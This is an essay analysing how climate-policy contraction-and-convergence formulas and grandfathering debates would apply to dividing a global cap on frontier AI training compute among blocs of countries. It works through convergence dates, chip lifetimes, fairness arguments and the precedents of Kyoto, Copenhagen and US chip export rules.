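Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, proposed 2050 as the convergence year in its 2000 report. It would also have stopped counting population changes in 2050, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Per capita emissions of nations should converge by 2050, says UK commission*. The commission wanted an adjustment period before rich and poor countries reached the same level of emissions per person, according to a news release reposted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS. It expected Britain to cut its own emissions by 60% over the fifty years to 2050.

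The economist Ross Garnaut also used 2050 in his 2008 climate review for Australia's governments. The slower the convergence, the more it favours countries that start above the world average over those that start below it. Garnaut therefore called the date "the main equity lever", in a passage reproduced in *C&C in Garnaut Report*.

Australia's Climate Change Authority (2014), in *Sharing the global emissions budget*, kept 2050 as the convergence year to balance a feasible transition against the goal of equal rights. Convergence in 2050 would have given Australia about 1.2% of the world's emissions budget for 2013–2050, close to its existing share of emissions, whereas immediate equality would have given it at most 0.4%.

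Meyer's own example was quicker, with shares converging by 2030.

Garnaut added an exception for fast-growing countries such as China, whose emissions per person were already close to the world average. Under ordinary convergence, these countries would have had to stop increasing their emissions almost at once or buy many permits. For a transitional period, he let developing countries' allowances grow at half the rate of their economies if that was faster than the formula allowed. He cut rich countries' allowances more quickly to make room. The Climate Change Authority found that this reduced Australia's budget by about a fifth.

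In the compute example, bloc B is in China's position. Its entitlement rises only from 15% to 17% of the cap, however fast it wants to build. But Garnaut argued that growing economies need energy, and a country can grow without training frontier models. Bloc A would also be very unlikely to give up compute faster so that its main rival could have more.

### What each year of delay is worth

Suppose the cap stays level for twenty years and shares converge in a straight line, using the base-year form of the formula. The blocs then receive these shares of all the compute allowed over the twenty years:

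| Years until shares are equal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 17% | 72% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| 20 | 38% | 16% | 46% |

If shares were equal from the first year, A would get 4%. A five-year transition gives it almost three times as much, and a twenty-year transition more than nine times as much.

A starts 71 percentage points above its population share, and a later convergence year lets it keep more of that excess. With convergence in five years, A keeps four-fifths of the excess in the first year, three-fifths in the second, two-fifths in the third, one-fifth in the fourth and none in the fifth. These add up to two years of the original excess. For a transition of n years, the total is (n − 1) ÷ 2 years.

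Each extra year of transition therefore gives A another half a year's excess. Under a cap of 10^28 FLOP a year, that is about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly all of which comes from C. This is enough for about three and a half training runs of the largest size that Bornstein and Bedi describe.

Governments can use the date to control allocations only if they also fix the schedule. On the Global Commons Institute's linear schedule, as Wittmann reads it, a ten-year transition gives A about as much as a straight-line transition lasting a little over six years. On the institute's exponential schedule with a = 4, it gives A as much as a straight-line transition lasting twelve years. A government that won an early date could lose most of the benefit by accepting a schedule that puts most of the change near the end.

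### When a faster contraction needs an earlier date

According to the Global Commons Institute, Turner agreed in 2009 that a faster contraction needs a faster convergence when he was asked about the World Economic Forum's call for an 80% cut in global emissions by 2050. A cut that steep would shorten the time developing countries have to raise their emissions before cutting them. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the UN's climate science panel, gave another reason for faster convergence a few months later, saying it was one way to answer complaints about past emissions.

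If the compute cap falls by 20% a year and shares converge over ten years, A gets 44% of the twenty-year total, compared with 20% under a level cap. This is because most of the compute is available in the early years, when A's share is still large. Shares would have to converge in three or four years to bring A back to about 20%.

But these are shares of FLOP, and a cap that falls only as fast as algorithms improve doesn't raise A's share of what the compute can achieve. Turner's argument applies to compute when the cap falls faster than that, or when A keeps the best algorithms to itself.

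### How long chips last

The best argument for a slow convergence in emissions is that power stations are expensive and often run for forty years or more. A government that closes one early wastes money and may cause a shortage of electricity. If it waits until each station wears out, it can change the whole system in about forty years, so a transition that started in 2010 would finish around 2050.

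The same reasoning gives a much shorter period for compute. Large cloud companies have usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Chips can run for longer than this accounting estimate, and companies can replace them earlier when newer ones do the same work with less electricity. But power stations last so much longer than chips that the exact figure hardly matters.

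Suppose A trains its frontier models on H100s. A would need about 600,000 of them to use 75% of a cap of 10^28 FLOP, by the arithmetic used earlier for a country with 1% of the world's people. If the chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, 100,000 wear out each year. To reach its equal share in six years, A would have to remove about 95,000 chips a year from frontier training, which it could do by not replacing chips as they wear out.

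In practice A wouldn't need to wait for the chips to wear out, since it could move them to work outside the cap. A's 600,000 training chips are also only about 4% of the 15 million H100-equivalents it would hold if the world had 20 million. Its companies would lose the right to train many frontier models, which could cost them a great deal, but very little of their hardware would go to waste.

Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, but they too can serve work outside the cap, so they don't justify a transition of several decades. If the cap covered all AI compute, A would have a much better case for extra time, because it would have to switch off most of its chips and leave the buildings empty.

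### What latecomers would have to build

A transition can also give latecomers time to prepare. If they can't use a larger entitlement in year five, an early convergence date seems to take compute from A without much benefit to anyone else.

How much they have to build depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10^28 FLOP, a country with 1% of the world's people would eventually need about 8,000 H100s. These would draw about 11 megawatts if each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. All of C would need about 630,000 chips and 0.9 gigawatts, less than one large nuclear reactor produces.

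Data centres commonly take two or three years to build, and longer if the site needs a new power line or power station. With convergence in five years, the country in the example would have to add about 1,600 chips a year, which draw a little over 2 megawatts. Many countries could manage that even if much of their population lacks reliable electricity. They could also rent chips abroad while they build, or share one data centre with their neighbours.

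Staff are probably harder to find than electricity. Training a frontier model takes engineers who have done it before, and most of them work for a few American and Chinese companies. A country that starts with students might need most of a decade to build a good team. It can hire experienced engineers sooner if it pays enough, but there are only a few thousand of them, too few for dozens of countries to do this.

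None of this is a strong reason to delay the entitlement itself, since a country that isn't ready can leave its share unused or, if the treaty allows, sell it. An early date would also help the country attract investors and engineers.

A much looser cap would justify a later convergence year. With a cap of 10^30 FLOP a year, C would need about 63 million H100s and 88 gigawatts of electricity to use its equal share. It couldn't build that in five years, so a transition of ten or fifteen years would be more realistic. But governments that allowed that much training would presumably be less worried about AI.

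No convergence date would help a country whose suppliers refuse to sell or rent it chips. The treaty would have to separately guarantee access to chips.

### If the decisive years come early

With emissions, a late convergence year leaves poor countries with less than an equal share for longer, but they eventually get to use the same atmosphere as everyone else. With AI, one country might gain a lasting advantage within a few years, for example by using AI systems to do its research or strengthen its armed forces. Equal shares of compute would be worth much less after that.

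Nobody knows when those years will come. Some forecasts made in 2026 put an automated coder, a system that could take over the programming at an AI company, at around 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for general AI. These forecasts disagree less than the dates suggest, because they concern different milestones. The institute's definition of general AI requires it to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the 2050 figure assumes that this happens before 2100.

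Suppose a treaty uses 2027 as its base year and sets the first entitlements for 2028. The table gives A's share of the cap in three years that could be decisive, assuming shares converge linearly.

| Convergence year | A's share in 2028 | A's share in 2035 | A's share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 61% | 4% | 4% |
| 2037 | 68% | 18% | 4% |
| 2047 | 71% | 47% | 4% |
| 2050 | 72% | 50% | 4% |

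If 2028 is decisive, none of these dates helps latecomers much. Even the earliest leaves A with 61% of the world's frontier compute that year, so latecomers would need equal shares immediately or some other guarantee, such as access to the models A trains. If 2050 is decisive, every date in the table makes shares equal by then, though an earlier date gives latecomers more compute and experience before then.

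The choice matters most for the years in between. If 2035 is decisive, A has an equal share under the earliest date and half the world's total under 2050, the date most climate planners chose. A government that thinks a breakthrough in the mid-2030s is at all likely therefore has a good reason to reject 2050, even if it thinks a later one is more likely.

The cap would also change the forecasts, which assume that companies can keep increasing their compute. At the slower pace calculated earlier for a level cap, a system expected in 2028 might arrive around 2030. By then A would have 32% of the cap if shares converged by 2032, and 54% if they converged by 2037. An early convergence date could therefore make a large difference even if the shortest forecasts are right about a world without a cap.

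If frontier AI is dangerous, a fast convergence could give it to many new developers just as the systems become most powerful, before those developers have learned to test and secure them. A low ceiling on each training run and shared safety evaluators would reduce this risk, but both take time to set up. This risk is a better reason for delay than the cost of A's chips, but it would justify waiting only a few years, and the wait should end once the evaluators are working.

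The other difficulty is getting A to agree. An early date would require its government to give up most of its share within a few years, possibly when it most wanted to keep it. If A refuses to sign for that reason, latecomers get neither equal shares nor a cap. They might reasonably accept ten years instead of five to get A to sign. Accepting twenty would be much harder to defend, because A could have most of the world's frontier compute until after the technology had had its main effects.

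### Tying convergence to the cap

Governments could make convergence depend on events instead of naming a year. The Regensburg formula, for example, ties convergence to total world emissions. *The Regensburg Model* (Sargl, Wolfsteiner and Wittmann, 2017) offered the formula as another way to calculate converging emissions after the Paris climate agreement.

In symbols, its population weight is:

w(t) = [K(0) − K(t)] ÷ [K(0) − K(n)]

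K(0), K(t) and K(n) are the world totals in the base year, the current year and the convergence year. This formula applies the weight to the countries' amounts, while the formulas based on dates apply it to their percentages of the total.

*Calculation of Paris-compatible Emission Targets and CO2 Budgets* (Sargl, Wittmann and Wolfsteiner, 2024) calculates the convergence year from a level of emissions per person that the user picks, such as half a tonne of carbon dioxide. Countries converge in the year when the world average falls to that level. The formula incorporates Turner's point, because a smaller global budget makes the average fall faster and countries converge sooner.

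Wittmann also proves that once governments have fixed the start, the end and the total for the whole period, a country's own total does not depend on how the cuts are spread over the years between. No country could therefore gain by arguing for early or late cuts, as A could under a schedule based on dates.

However, the formula favours countries that start with high emissions. Sargl and colleagues find that, on a straight-line path to zero emissions, it divides only 11% of the carbon budget by population and the other 89% by past emissions. They regard the results as a minimum that rich countries should meet. With a global budget of 550 billion tonnes from 2020, India would have to cut its emissions by 30% between 2019 and 2030, although its emissions per person started at less than half the world average.

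The result would be similar for compute. If the cap fell by 20% a year for ten years, A would receive 60% of the total under the Regensburg formula, compared with 48% under the straight-line schedule based on dates. C would receive 25% instead of 36%. Its entitlement would also start falling in the first year, from 10 units towards 8.5, whereas under the straight-line schedule it would rise to about 16 before falling.

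If the cap stays level, the formula is undefined because the weight is zero divided by zero. The formula also gives perverse results if governments revise the cap as they learn more about AI. Suppose they plan to lower it from 100 units to 80 and have reached 90. The cut is half complete, and C is entitled to about 37 units. Evaluators then find that AI is safer than expected, and governments raise the cap to 95. Now only a quarter of the cut is complete, so C's entitlement falls to 23 units even though the world total has risen. A's entitlement rises from 39 units to 57.

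### A fixed date that can only move forward

Governments could choose other triggers. In the threshold variant that Höhne and colleagues proposed, as the Climate Change Authority describes it, every country gets the same number of years to converge, starting when it reaches the threshold. For compute, this might give B very little extra time, because B is already close to the average.

A treaty could also delay convergence until latecomers had enough data centres, but A could then prolong the delay by refusing to sell them chips.

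Or shares could converge within a year or two of some AI milestone, such as an automated coder. That would fit the uncertainty in the forecasts better than any fixed date. But the companies most likely to reach the milestone are in A, and they would know about it first. They would have a reason to hide the system or argue that it fell just short. By the time outside evaluators proved otherwise, A might already have used the system to get further ahead.

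A calendar date avoids these disputes because nobody has to judge whether it has been reached. But governments have to choose it before they know how fast AI will develop. They could partly address this by setting a date five or six years away that a milestone could bring forward but never push back. A would still have a reason to hide its progress, but hiding it could not delay convergence past the date in the treaty.

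## The charge that gradual convergence is grandfathering

A fixed convergence date limits how long bloc A keeps more than an equal share of compute, but it doesn't justify giving A more in the first place. Many climate philosophers call this kind of head start grandfathering and consider it unjust. For compute, the charge is mostly right. Past use doesn't entitle A to a larger share, and the cost of adjusting justifies at most some help for its companies. The remaining defence is that A won't sign without a head start. This is plausible, but the record of climate and chip policy supports it only weakly.

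### What grandfathering means

*What is grandfathering?* (Knight 2012) defines grandfathering as the view that past emissions increase an actor's entitlement to future emissions. In the strong version, only past emissions count, so a country that produced 20% of past emissions gets 20% of future permits. In the moderate version, past emissions are one reason to give a country more permits, but other reasons can outweigh it. A weak version uses past emissions only to break ties, and Knight sets it aside.

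The convergence formula builds in the moderate version of grandfathering. Suppose two countries each have 1% of the world's people, but in the base year one had 2% of the world's compute and the other had none. Under a ten-year straight-line schedule, the first country gets 1.9% of the cap in year one and the second gets 0.1%. In year five they get 1.5% and 0.5%, and in year ten each gets 1%. Their shares differ before year ten only because they had different amounts of compute in the base year.

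The Global Commons Institute's version of the rule has the same feature, because each year's share carries forward part of the previous year's. A different schedule can shrink the effect, but only a jump to equal shares in the first year removes it. Over the ten years of the straight-line schedule, 45% of the compute still follows base-year shares. Knight therefore classes contraction and convergence as moderate grandfathering, and the 2009 United Nations survey also described it as partly grandfathering.

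People defend grandfathering on different grounds. Some say that past use creates a right, much as clearing a field might. Others say only that people who have built their lives or businesses around heavy use would suffer if they had to stop suddenly, and so have a claim that fades as they adjust. Negotiators often point out instead that heavy users have to agree to the treaty.

Each of these arguments would justify a different treaty. A right has no obvious end date, while a claim based on the cost of adjusting lasts only as long as the adjustment. A bargaining concession needs to be only large enough to get a signature.

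### The charge in climate ethics

In 2009 the political philosopher Simon Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. One of his objections, as Knight reports it, is that applying the strong version worldwide would keep poor countries from developing enough to meet their citizens' basic needs. Contraction and convergence avoids the worst of this because low emitters' shares rise from the first year, but those shares start so low that some of the harm remains.

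Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) objected to gradual convergence itself in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries in Robiou du Pont*, a response to a study that had rated the climate pledges of richer economies such as the European Union as more equitable than those of India and China. The study used five ways of sharing out emissions, one of which was grandfathering. Two others, based on equal shares per person and on ability to pay, started from existing emissions and moved gradually to those principles.

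Global emissions have to fall quickly, so countries will use much of the remaining carbon budget in the early years, when allowances still depend mostly on past emissions. Kartha and colleagues found that nearly half of the budget was allocated according to past emissions, even in approaches with labels such as "equal per capita". They also rejected the argument that countries need time to adapt. The allowances could be traded, so a country whose allowance fell below its emissions could pay for cuts elsewhere.

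The same objection applies to compute in about the same proportion. If the cap fell by 20% a year, the part allocated according to base-year shares would rise from 45% to 62%.

In *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021) reviewed sixteen studies that calculated countries' fair contributions. Ten presented their results as neutral, and grandfathering was the principle those ten used most. Dooley and colleagues conclude that it isn't a defensible principle of equity, because it lets polluters avoid paying and leaves vulnerable people worse off. They add that researchers can't fix this by averaging it with a fairer principle, since a guarantee for the poor and a guarantee for the rich contradict each other. They also point out that the word comes from racist voting laws passed after the American Civil War. Those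 laws typically excused men from new voting tests if their forefathers had been able to vote, an exemption that excluded nearly all Black citizens.

Caney and Singer signed both papers. As described earlier, Singer argued for equal shares of the atmosphere, so one can support the goal of contraction and convergence and still reject the gradual route to it. But Dooley and colleagues would not be satisfied with equal shares either, because people's needs are unequal.

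Kartha and colleagues had criticised an earlier study by Robiou du Pont, who has since worked out an alternative with Dekker and other colleagues. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (2025) sets each country's allowance from the first year according to its wealth and its responsibility for past emissions, whatever it emits now. Under this method, the allowances of the United States, Canada and Australia become negative before 2035. These countries could not cut their own emissions that fast, so they would have to pay for large cuts abroad.

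They also point out that researchers restart a gradual path from the latest emissions each time they update it. A country that has done too little therefore gets an easier target, and this problem gets worse with time.

A compute treaty could have the same fault when it came up for renewal. On the ten-year straight line, A's use should fall to 39.5% of the cap in year five. Suppose it still uses 60%, and governments respond by drawing a new line from 60% to 4% in year ten. Over the last five years, A would then receive 1.32 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 0.91 × 10^28. By breaking the treaty, A would have gained enough compute for about four extra training runs of the largest size that Bornstein and Bedi describe, in addition to the excess it had already used.

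Part of the climate charge is weaker for compute, because poor countries need energy to escape poverty, while few basic needs depend on training a frontier model. But the polluter-pays objection is at least as strong. If governments cap frontier compute because it endangers everyone, the formula gives the largest allowances to those who have done most to create the danger.

### Whether past use creates a right

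The most developed argument for a right comes from Bovens, who starts from the philosopher John Locke's account of how people come to own land. In that account, people may fence off and farm part of any unused common land, provided that they leave enough and as good for everyone else and don't take more than they can use. Once nobody can fence off more without making someone worse off, the fencing stops. The farmers keep what they have, although some have large farms and other people have none.

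Bovens applies this to the atmosphere. He argues that the first steam engine in England did no noticeable harm, so countries that industrialised early acquired some claim to go on using the atmosphere as they had before emissions became dangerous. He also argues that people already accept similar claims elsewhere. When fish stocks run low, for example, the European Union takes into account how much each country's economy depends on fishing, rather than giving every country the same catch per person.

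He doesn't think heavy emitters can keep their shares forever. If the United States emitted 100 times as much per person as India when the limit was reached, fixing that ratio permanently would, in his words, border on "moral madness". When a lake becomes crowded, the authorities can reasonably license the existing boats and allow no more, because a newcomer loses only a hobby, but a country that cannot industrialise loses in almost every part of life. Locke's condition that people leave enough for others therefore still matters after they have acquired something, and a fair claim can weaken if it later leaves others very badly off.

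Bovens concludes that emission rights should converge steadily from an "unashamedly unequal" start. He also wants rich countries to help pay for cuts and adaptation in developing ones. Apart from these payments, his proposal is close to contraction and convergence, so his argument is the best available test of whether A has earned its starting share.

Even on Bovens's view, A could claim only the share it had when the world's total first became unsafe, not its base-year share, because anything taken after that point broke Locke's condition, whether or not anyone knew. Bovens thinks today's inequalities in emissions had roughly taken shape by then. The date matters much more for compute because compute has grown so fast. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and passed the safe level two years before the base year, about nine-tenths of the base-year compute was added after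 that point. The American share was probably smaller at the earlier date too, since it has been rising.

A could answer that the world hasn't yet reached the unsafe level, and that the cap is meant to keep it from getting there. A's past training would then be harmless, like the emissions of the first steam engine. Most heavy emitters don't have as good an argument. The people who made the investments are also still alive, so A avoids Knight's objection that it is plainly unjust to base anyone's emission rights on what long-dead ancestors did.

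But the argument still has to pass the test of the lake. Governments would hardly agree to a worldwide cap on frontier AI unless they expected it to become very powerful, and the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as doing scientific research or finding weaknesses in software, are also valuable. If frontier AI were a minor industry, a country shut out of it would be like someone who can't get a boat licence, because it could still use existing models and develop other industries. The stronger the case for the cap, the more that country resembles one shut out of industry altogether, and the weaker A's right becomes.

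Knight has a more basic objection to Bovens. The right to take from a commons seems fair at first because everyone has it, but people born later find nothing left to take. Their position depends on what they inherit, for which they deserve neither credit nor blame. With compute, people of the same generation can be shut out too. A Kenyan engineer the same age as the founders of an American AI company had no realistic chance to build a frontier data centre before the cap.

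The formula also gives the right to the wrong holder. In Locke's story, the farmer who cleared the field keeps it. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but the formula would give the larger share to the United States as a country. Most Americans have done nothing to earn a share 18 times the world average. Any claim the companies have is to their chips, which they keep under the treaty.

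It's hard to see how a right could depend on a single base year, though a base year is a convenient way to measure where a transition starts. Knight notes that nothing morally important separates what someone emitted 364 days ago from what they emitted 365 days ago, and prefers to use average emissions per year of a person's life. If a treaty counted FLOP used in 2027, a laboratory that finished its largest training run in December 2026 would get almost no credit for it.

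### Whether the cost of adjusting justifies a larger share

*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) gives a defence that does not rely on such a right. Suppose two equally rich countries, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and together have to come down to 10. If each gets 5 tonnes, High has to halve its emissions while Low does nothing. Knight would rather give High about 6 tonnes and Low about 4, because High's people may be able to get to work only by car, so a sudden cut would hurt them more than a small cut would hurt Low's people.

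Knight argues that several theories of justice support this. A utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would accept it because it reduces total harm. An egalitarian would accept it because High's people would otherwise end up worse off than Low's, largely because of how their society developed before they had any say.

This supports much less than the convergence formula gives. Knight says almost any benefit would do more good in a poor country than in a rich one, so the claims of poor countries come first. Past emissions then matter mainly for dividing what is left among rich countries. For compute, the argument might justify giving the United States somewhat more per person than Europe, but it can't justify giving A 67.9% of the cap in year one while C, with 79% of the world's people, gets 16.9%.

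Knight's real example also shows how easily moderate grandfathering becomes strong. Australia and Germany were about equally rich, but Australia emitted 18.2 tonnes per person and Germany about 9. Knight suggests cutting these to 8 and 4 tonnes. Both cuts are about 56%, though Knight gives Germany's as 44%. The two countries' emissions would therefore stay in almost exactly the same ratio, as they would if only past emissions counted.

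Trade weakens the argument further. Robiou du Pont and colleagues point out that the argument depends on the cost of cutting emissions at home, which is no longer decisive once a country can buy allowances. Knight anticipated this and replied that High would still be worse off because it would have to pay. That's true, but for compute the payment might be small. The roughly $10 billion a year estimated earlier is about 1% of what the world spends on AI chips and data centres, and even ten times as much would be about 10%.

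If the treaty banned trade, A would have to cut its frontier training, but the effects would differ from those of an abrupt cut in emissions. Its companies could move their training chips to other work, and ordinary Americans could keep using the models they already have. Most of the loss would fall on the investors and employees of a few laboratories, and governments could address it with notice or compensation, without giving a whole country a larger share for ten years.

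It may also matter whether those investors should have seen a limit coming. The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that people have no claim to compensation for losing an advantage that they should have recognised as obviously illegitimate. For carbon emissions, he says they should have recognised this by 1995. Knight replies that individuals aren't responsible for their countries' emissions, and that drivers can't easily see the harm their cars do to strangers decades later.

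The heads of AI companies can't use Knight's reply so easily. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, it multiplied roughly twentyfold by the end of 2025, so about 95% of the compute at that date was added after they signed.

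A company can know about a risk without doing anything obviously illegitimate. No government had set a limit, several were encouraging companies to build faster, and most of the chips do work other than frontier training. Some developers also believed the technology would be safer in their hands than in a rival's. So the warning probably doesn't cancel every claim to help, but it does make it hard for the companies to say they could not have expected restrictions.

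A claim based on the cost of adjusting is also supposed to fade. A's entitlement does fall every year, and it drops below C's in year five. But by the end of that year A would have received 54% of all the frontier compute allowed since the treaty began, and C only 31%. A's total per person would be about 35 times C's. A commuter who gets a few more years to give up a car doesn't gain a lasting advantage over people who take the bus, but A could gain one over C. If early training gives A better algorithms, more experienced engineers and AI systems that help with research, its advantage could keep growing while its share shrinks.

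### Whether a head start wins agreement

The remaining defence accepts that the head start is unfair. Bovens compares allowing it to making concessions to the Mafia, which nobody considers fair but which may be better than a bloodbath. Knight similarly compares it to paying protection money, which may be permissible but doesn't make extortion legitimate.

This argument is stronger for compute than for the climate in one respect. A climate treaty without the United States can still cover most of the world's emissions, whereas a compute treaty without A would leave three-quarters of all compute uncapped. Latecomers would have no protection from A's systems, and their own shares would have little value. If A really would not sign without a head start, they might be right to grant it one.

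It doesn't follow that A should be offered its base-year share to sign. The share A would accept depends on what it could gain by staying out, which has no fixed relation to how many chips it had in a particular year. A might sign for 50% of the cap, or refuse even 75%. The formula also gives the same advantage to countries whose signatures matter far less. If the treaty counts chips by location, Malaysia would get a larger initial share because foreign companies have built data centres there, although a cap could probably work without Malaysia.

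A common formula does have one practical advantage in negotiations. A's government could defend a rule that applies to everyone more easily than a special payment to itself, and other governments could say they had agreed to a method rather than a demand. How much this helps depends on whether such formulas have ever brought in a reluctant power.

#### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the clearest case of grandfathering in a climate treaty. It set rich countries' limits as percentages of their 1990 emissions and set no limits for poor countries. According to Knight, most rich countries had to come down to 92%, while Australia could rise to 108% and Iceland to 110%. Dooley and colleagues consider this use of grandfathering instrumental, meaning that governments used it to get a result without having to believe it was fair.

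Grandfathering helped to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which most rich countries joined but the United States signed and never ratified. Months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited rich countries without also limiting developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Basing the American limit on past emissions did not meet either objection. A worldwide compute cap would meet the first, since it limits everyone, but A's companies would certainly raise the second.

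The treaty also achieved little overall. By 2009 global emissions had risen 25% since negotiators agreed to it, according to a World Bank report reproduced by the Global Commons Institute. Grandfathering isn't to blame for all of that growth, because much of it came from countries whose emissions the treaty didn't limit.

#### Copenhagen

Before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, supporters of contraction and convergence expected it to succeed where Kyoto had not. John Prescott, a former British deputy prime minister, called it "the only way we'll get everyone to agree". Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, thought that letting emissions per person converge could persuade the emerging economies to join.

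Governments did not adopt it. Early in the conference, someone leaked a draft that Denmark had prepared with other rich countries. As Bovens describes it, the draft would have halved global emissions by 2050 compared with 1990 and cut those of rich countries by 80%. Developing countries calculated that people in rich countries would still have about twice the allowance of their own people in 2050. They expected emissions per person to become equal much earlier, and they were furious about this and about proposed limits on emerging economies.

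The conference ended with an accord that set no specific targets for any country. Rich countries promised climate finance that would rise to $100 billion a year by 2020, and developing countries accepted some responsibility for setting their own targets.

Copenhagen shows that a concession to heavy users can lose the support of countries that use less, though it wasn't a direct test of contraction and convergence because the Danish draft never reached equal shares. For compute, a head start long enough to satisfy A might lead India or Brazil to refuse, and most of the world's people live in the countries that would be waiting for equal shares.

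#### Europe's carbon market and the Paris Agreement

The best evidence for making concessions comes from the European Union's carbon market. Knight reports that member states had to give businesses at least 95% of their permits free in 2005–2007 and at least 90% in 2008–2012. The free permits probably made industry more willing to accept the market. The market survived, and regulators auctioned a growing share of the permits.

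But companies in the European Union were subject to laws and courts that could make them comply when the concessions later shrank. No comparable authority could make A give up its share in year seven of a compute treaty. A gets its benefit first and makes most of its sacrifice later, so the other countries would have to trust it to comply.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own climate targets. Robiou du Pont and colleagues note that many high emitters' pledges look acceptable only under grandfathering. Heavy emitters have therefore given themselves an advantage without a formula. Contraction and convergence would at least set an end date for that advantage, which voluntary pledges don't do.

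#### The American limits on chips

The United States briefly tried national limits on AI chips. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan and Britain, could buy advanced American chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries, including India and Brazil, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

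A country could double its limit by signing a security agreement with the American government. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the limit. American cloud companies with special approval could build beyond the national limits, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The limits followed neither population nor past use. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland, with about 400,000. By the arithmetic used earlier, India would need about 140,000 H100s, nearly three times its limit, to use an equal per-person share of a cap of 10^28 FLOP a year. The requirement for cloud companies was closer to grandfathering, because it protected the American share of compute and had no convergence date.

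The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

This was an export rule, not a treaty, so it is only weak evidence of what the United States might accept in return for limits on others. But the rule did not cap total American compute and was designed to preserve the American lead, and the next administration still abandoned it within four months. An offer to let A keep most of its share for a while may not be enough for a government that dislikes limits in general.

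### What governments and Global South groups want in 2026

A head start gives the American government little reason to accept a cap in 2026. Trump has rejected international AI regulation altogether, and has not asked for a larger share or a later date in return for accepting one. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes American policy as deregulation meant to preserve the country's dominance. A future government could be more willing to bargain, especially after a serious accident, but its terms might not involve a base year.

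China's stated position is closer to the goal of equal shares, though it isn't an offer to accept a limit. Lean reports that the Chinese government wants global collaboration on AI, with equal rights and opportunities for all countries. China would gain little from the formula, because bloc B's share barely changes while its main rival starts far ahead. It might find a US head start harder to accept than many poorer countries would, because it competes most directly with A in the early years.

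India supported convergence in climate policy but did not join the 2026 call for keeping AI under human control. With about 18% of the world's people and few frontier chips, it would be among the countries that gain most from convergence and lose most from a long delay. It is unclear whether India would accept a cap, which its companies might see as an obstacle just as they were starting to build.

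Groups from developing countries have been more specific, though not about caps. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, both networks of civil society organisations, issued a joint statement before the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to Lean, they want international cooperation on AI to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase from the 1992 climate convention. In climate policy it means that all countries share the problem but rich ones should do more, because they caused more of it and can afford more.

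Applied to a compute cap, the principle would mean that A should make the first and largest cuts, because it has done the most frontier training and has the most money. The formula partly satisfies this, since A's share falls from the first year while C's rises. But A still has four times C's share in year one because of its past use, which conflicts with the principle.

However, the networks' demands are mostly about access and control. They want a global public compute facility, with a central hub coordinating research centres that researchers from developing countries could use. They also want a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and social scoring. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports their complaint that communities supplying labour, energy and minerals for AI have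 little influence over it and get few of the benefits.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made similar requests at the same meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for a Global Fund on AI, mandatory sharing of technology, and access to energy, compute and finance. It also calls for countries to keep room for their own policies, and argues that access to AI without the ability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". It doesn't mention a worldwide cap or a division of compute.

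Meeting some of these demands might make a head start easier to accept. At Copenhagen, developing countries agreed to more responsibility in an accord that also promised them money. Many latecomers would probably rather have usable chips next year than a larger entitlement in ten years. But others could see a cap as one more barrier, particularly if A kept most of the compute while the cap lasted. A treaty that offered latecomers only a slowly rising allowance for training frontier models would leave out most of what they asked for in Geneva.

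## Ways to reduce or repay the head start

In the ten-year straight-line example with a level cap, bloc A's head start equals 3.2 years of the world cap. Governments could shrink this head start by converging faster or by leaving latecomers unrestricted while they build. They could also let A have the head start but require it to repay the compute later, or to pay money for it from the beginning.

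### Faster convergence

Rajendra Pachauri suggested faster convergence as an answer to complaints about past emissions, and the Global Commons Institute quotes him as meaning faster "relative to the rate of contraction". With a ten-year transition, A's share of the ten-year total is 36% if the compute cap stays level and 48% if it falls by 20% a year. Halving the transition to five years lowers A's share under the falling cap to 30%, but two-thirds of that reduction only offsets the effect of the contraction. Under a level cap, the same five-year transition would leave A with 18%.

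Governments could also keep the ten-year date and make most of the change at the beginning. Wittmann lists a family of schedules that do this, with the population weight

w = 1 − (1 − x)^m

where x is the fraction of the period that has passed and m is a whole number that governments choose. Setting m to 1 gives the straight line. Higher values move more of the change into the first years, and with a very high value shares are practically equal from year one. The table uses the base-year form of the formula and a level cap.

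| Schedule | A's share in year one | A's extra compute, in years of the world's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, ten years | 67.9% | 3.2 |
| Straight line, five years | 60.8% | 1.4 |
| Front-loaded, ten years, m = 2 | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Front-loaded, ten years, m = 4 | 50.6% | 1.1 |
| Front-loaded, ten years, m = 10 | 28.8% | 0.35 |

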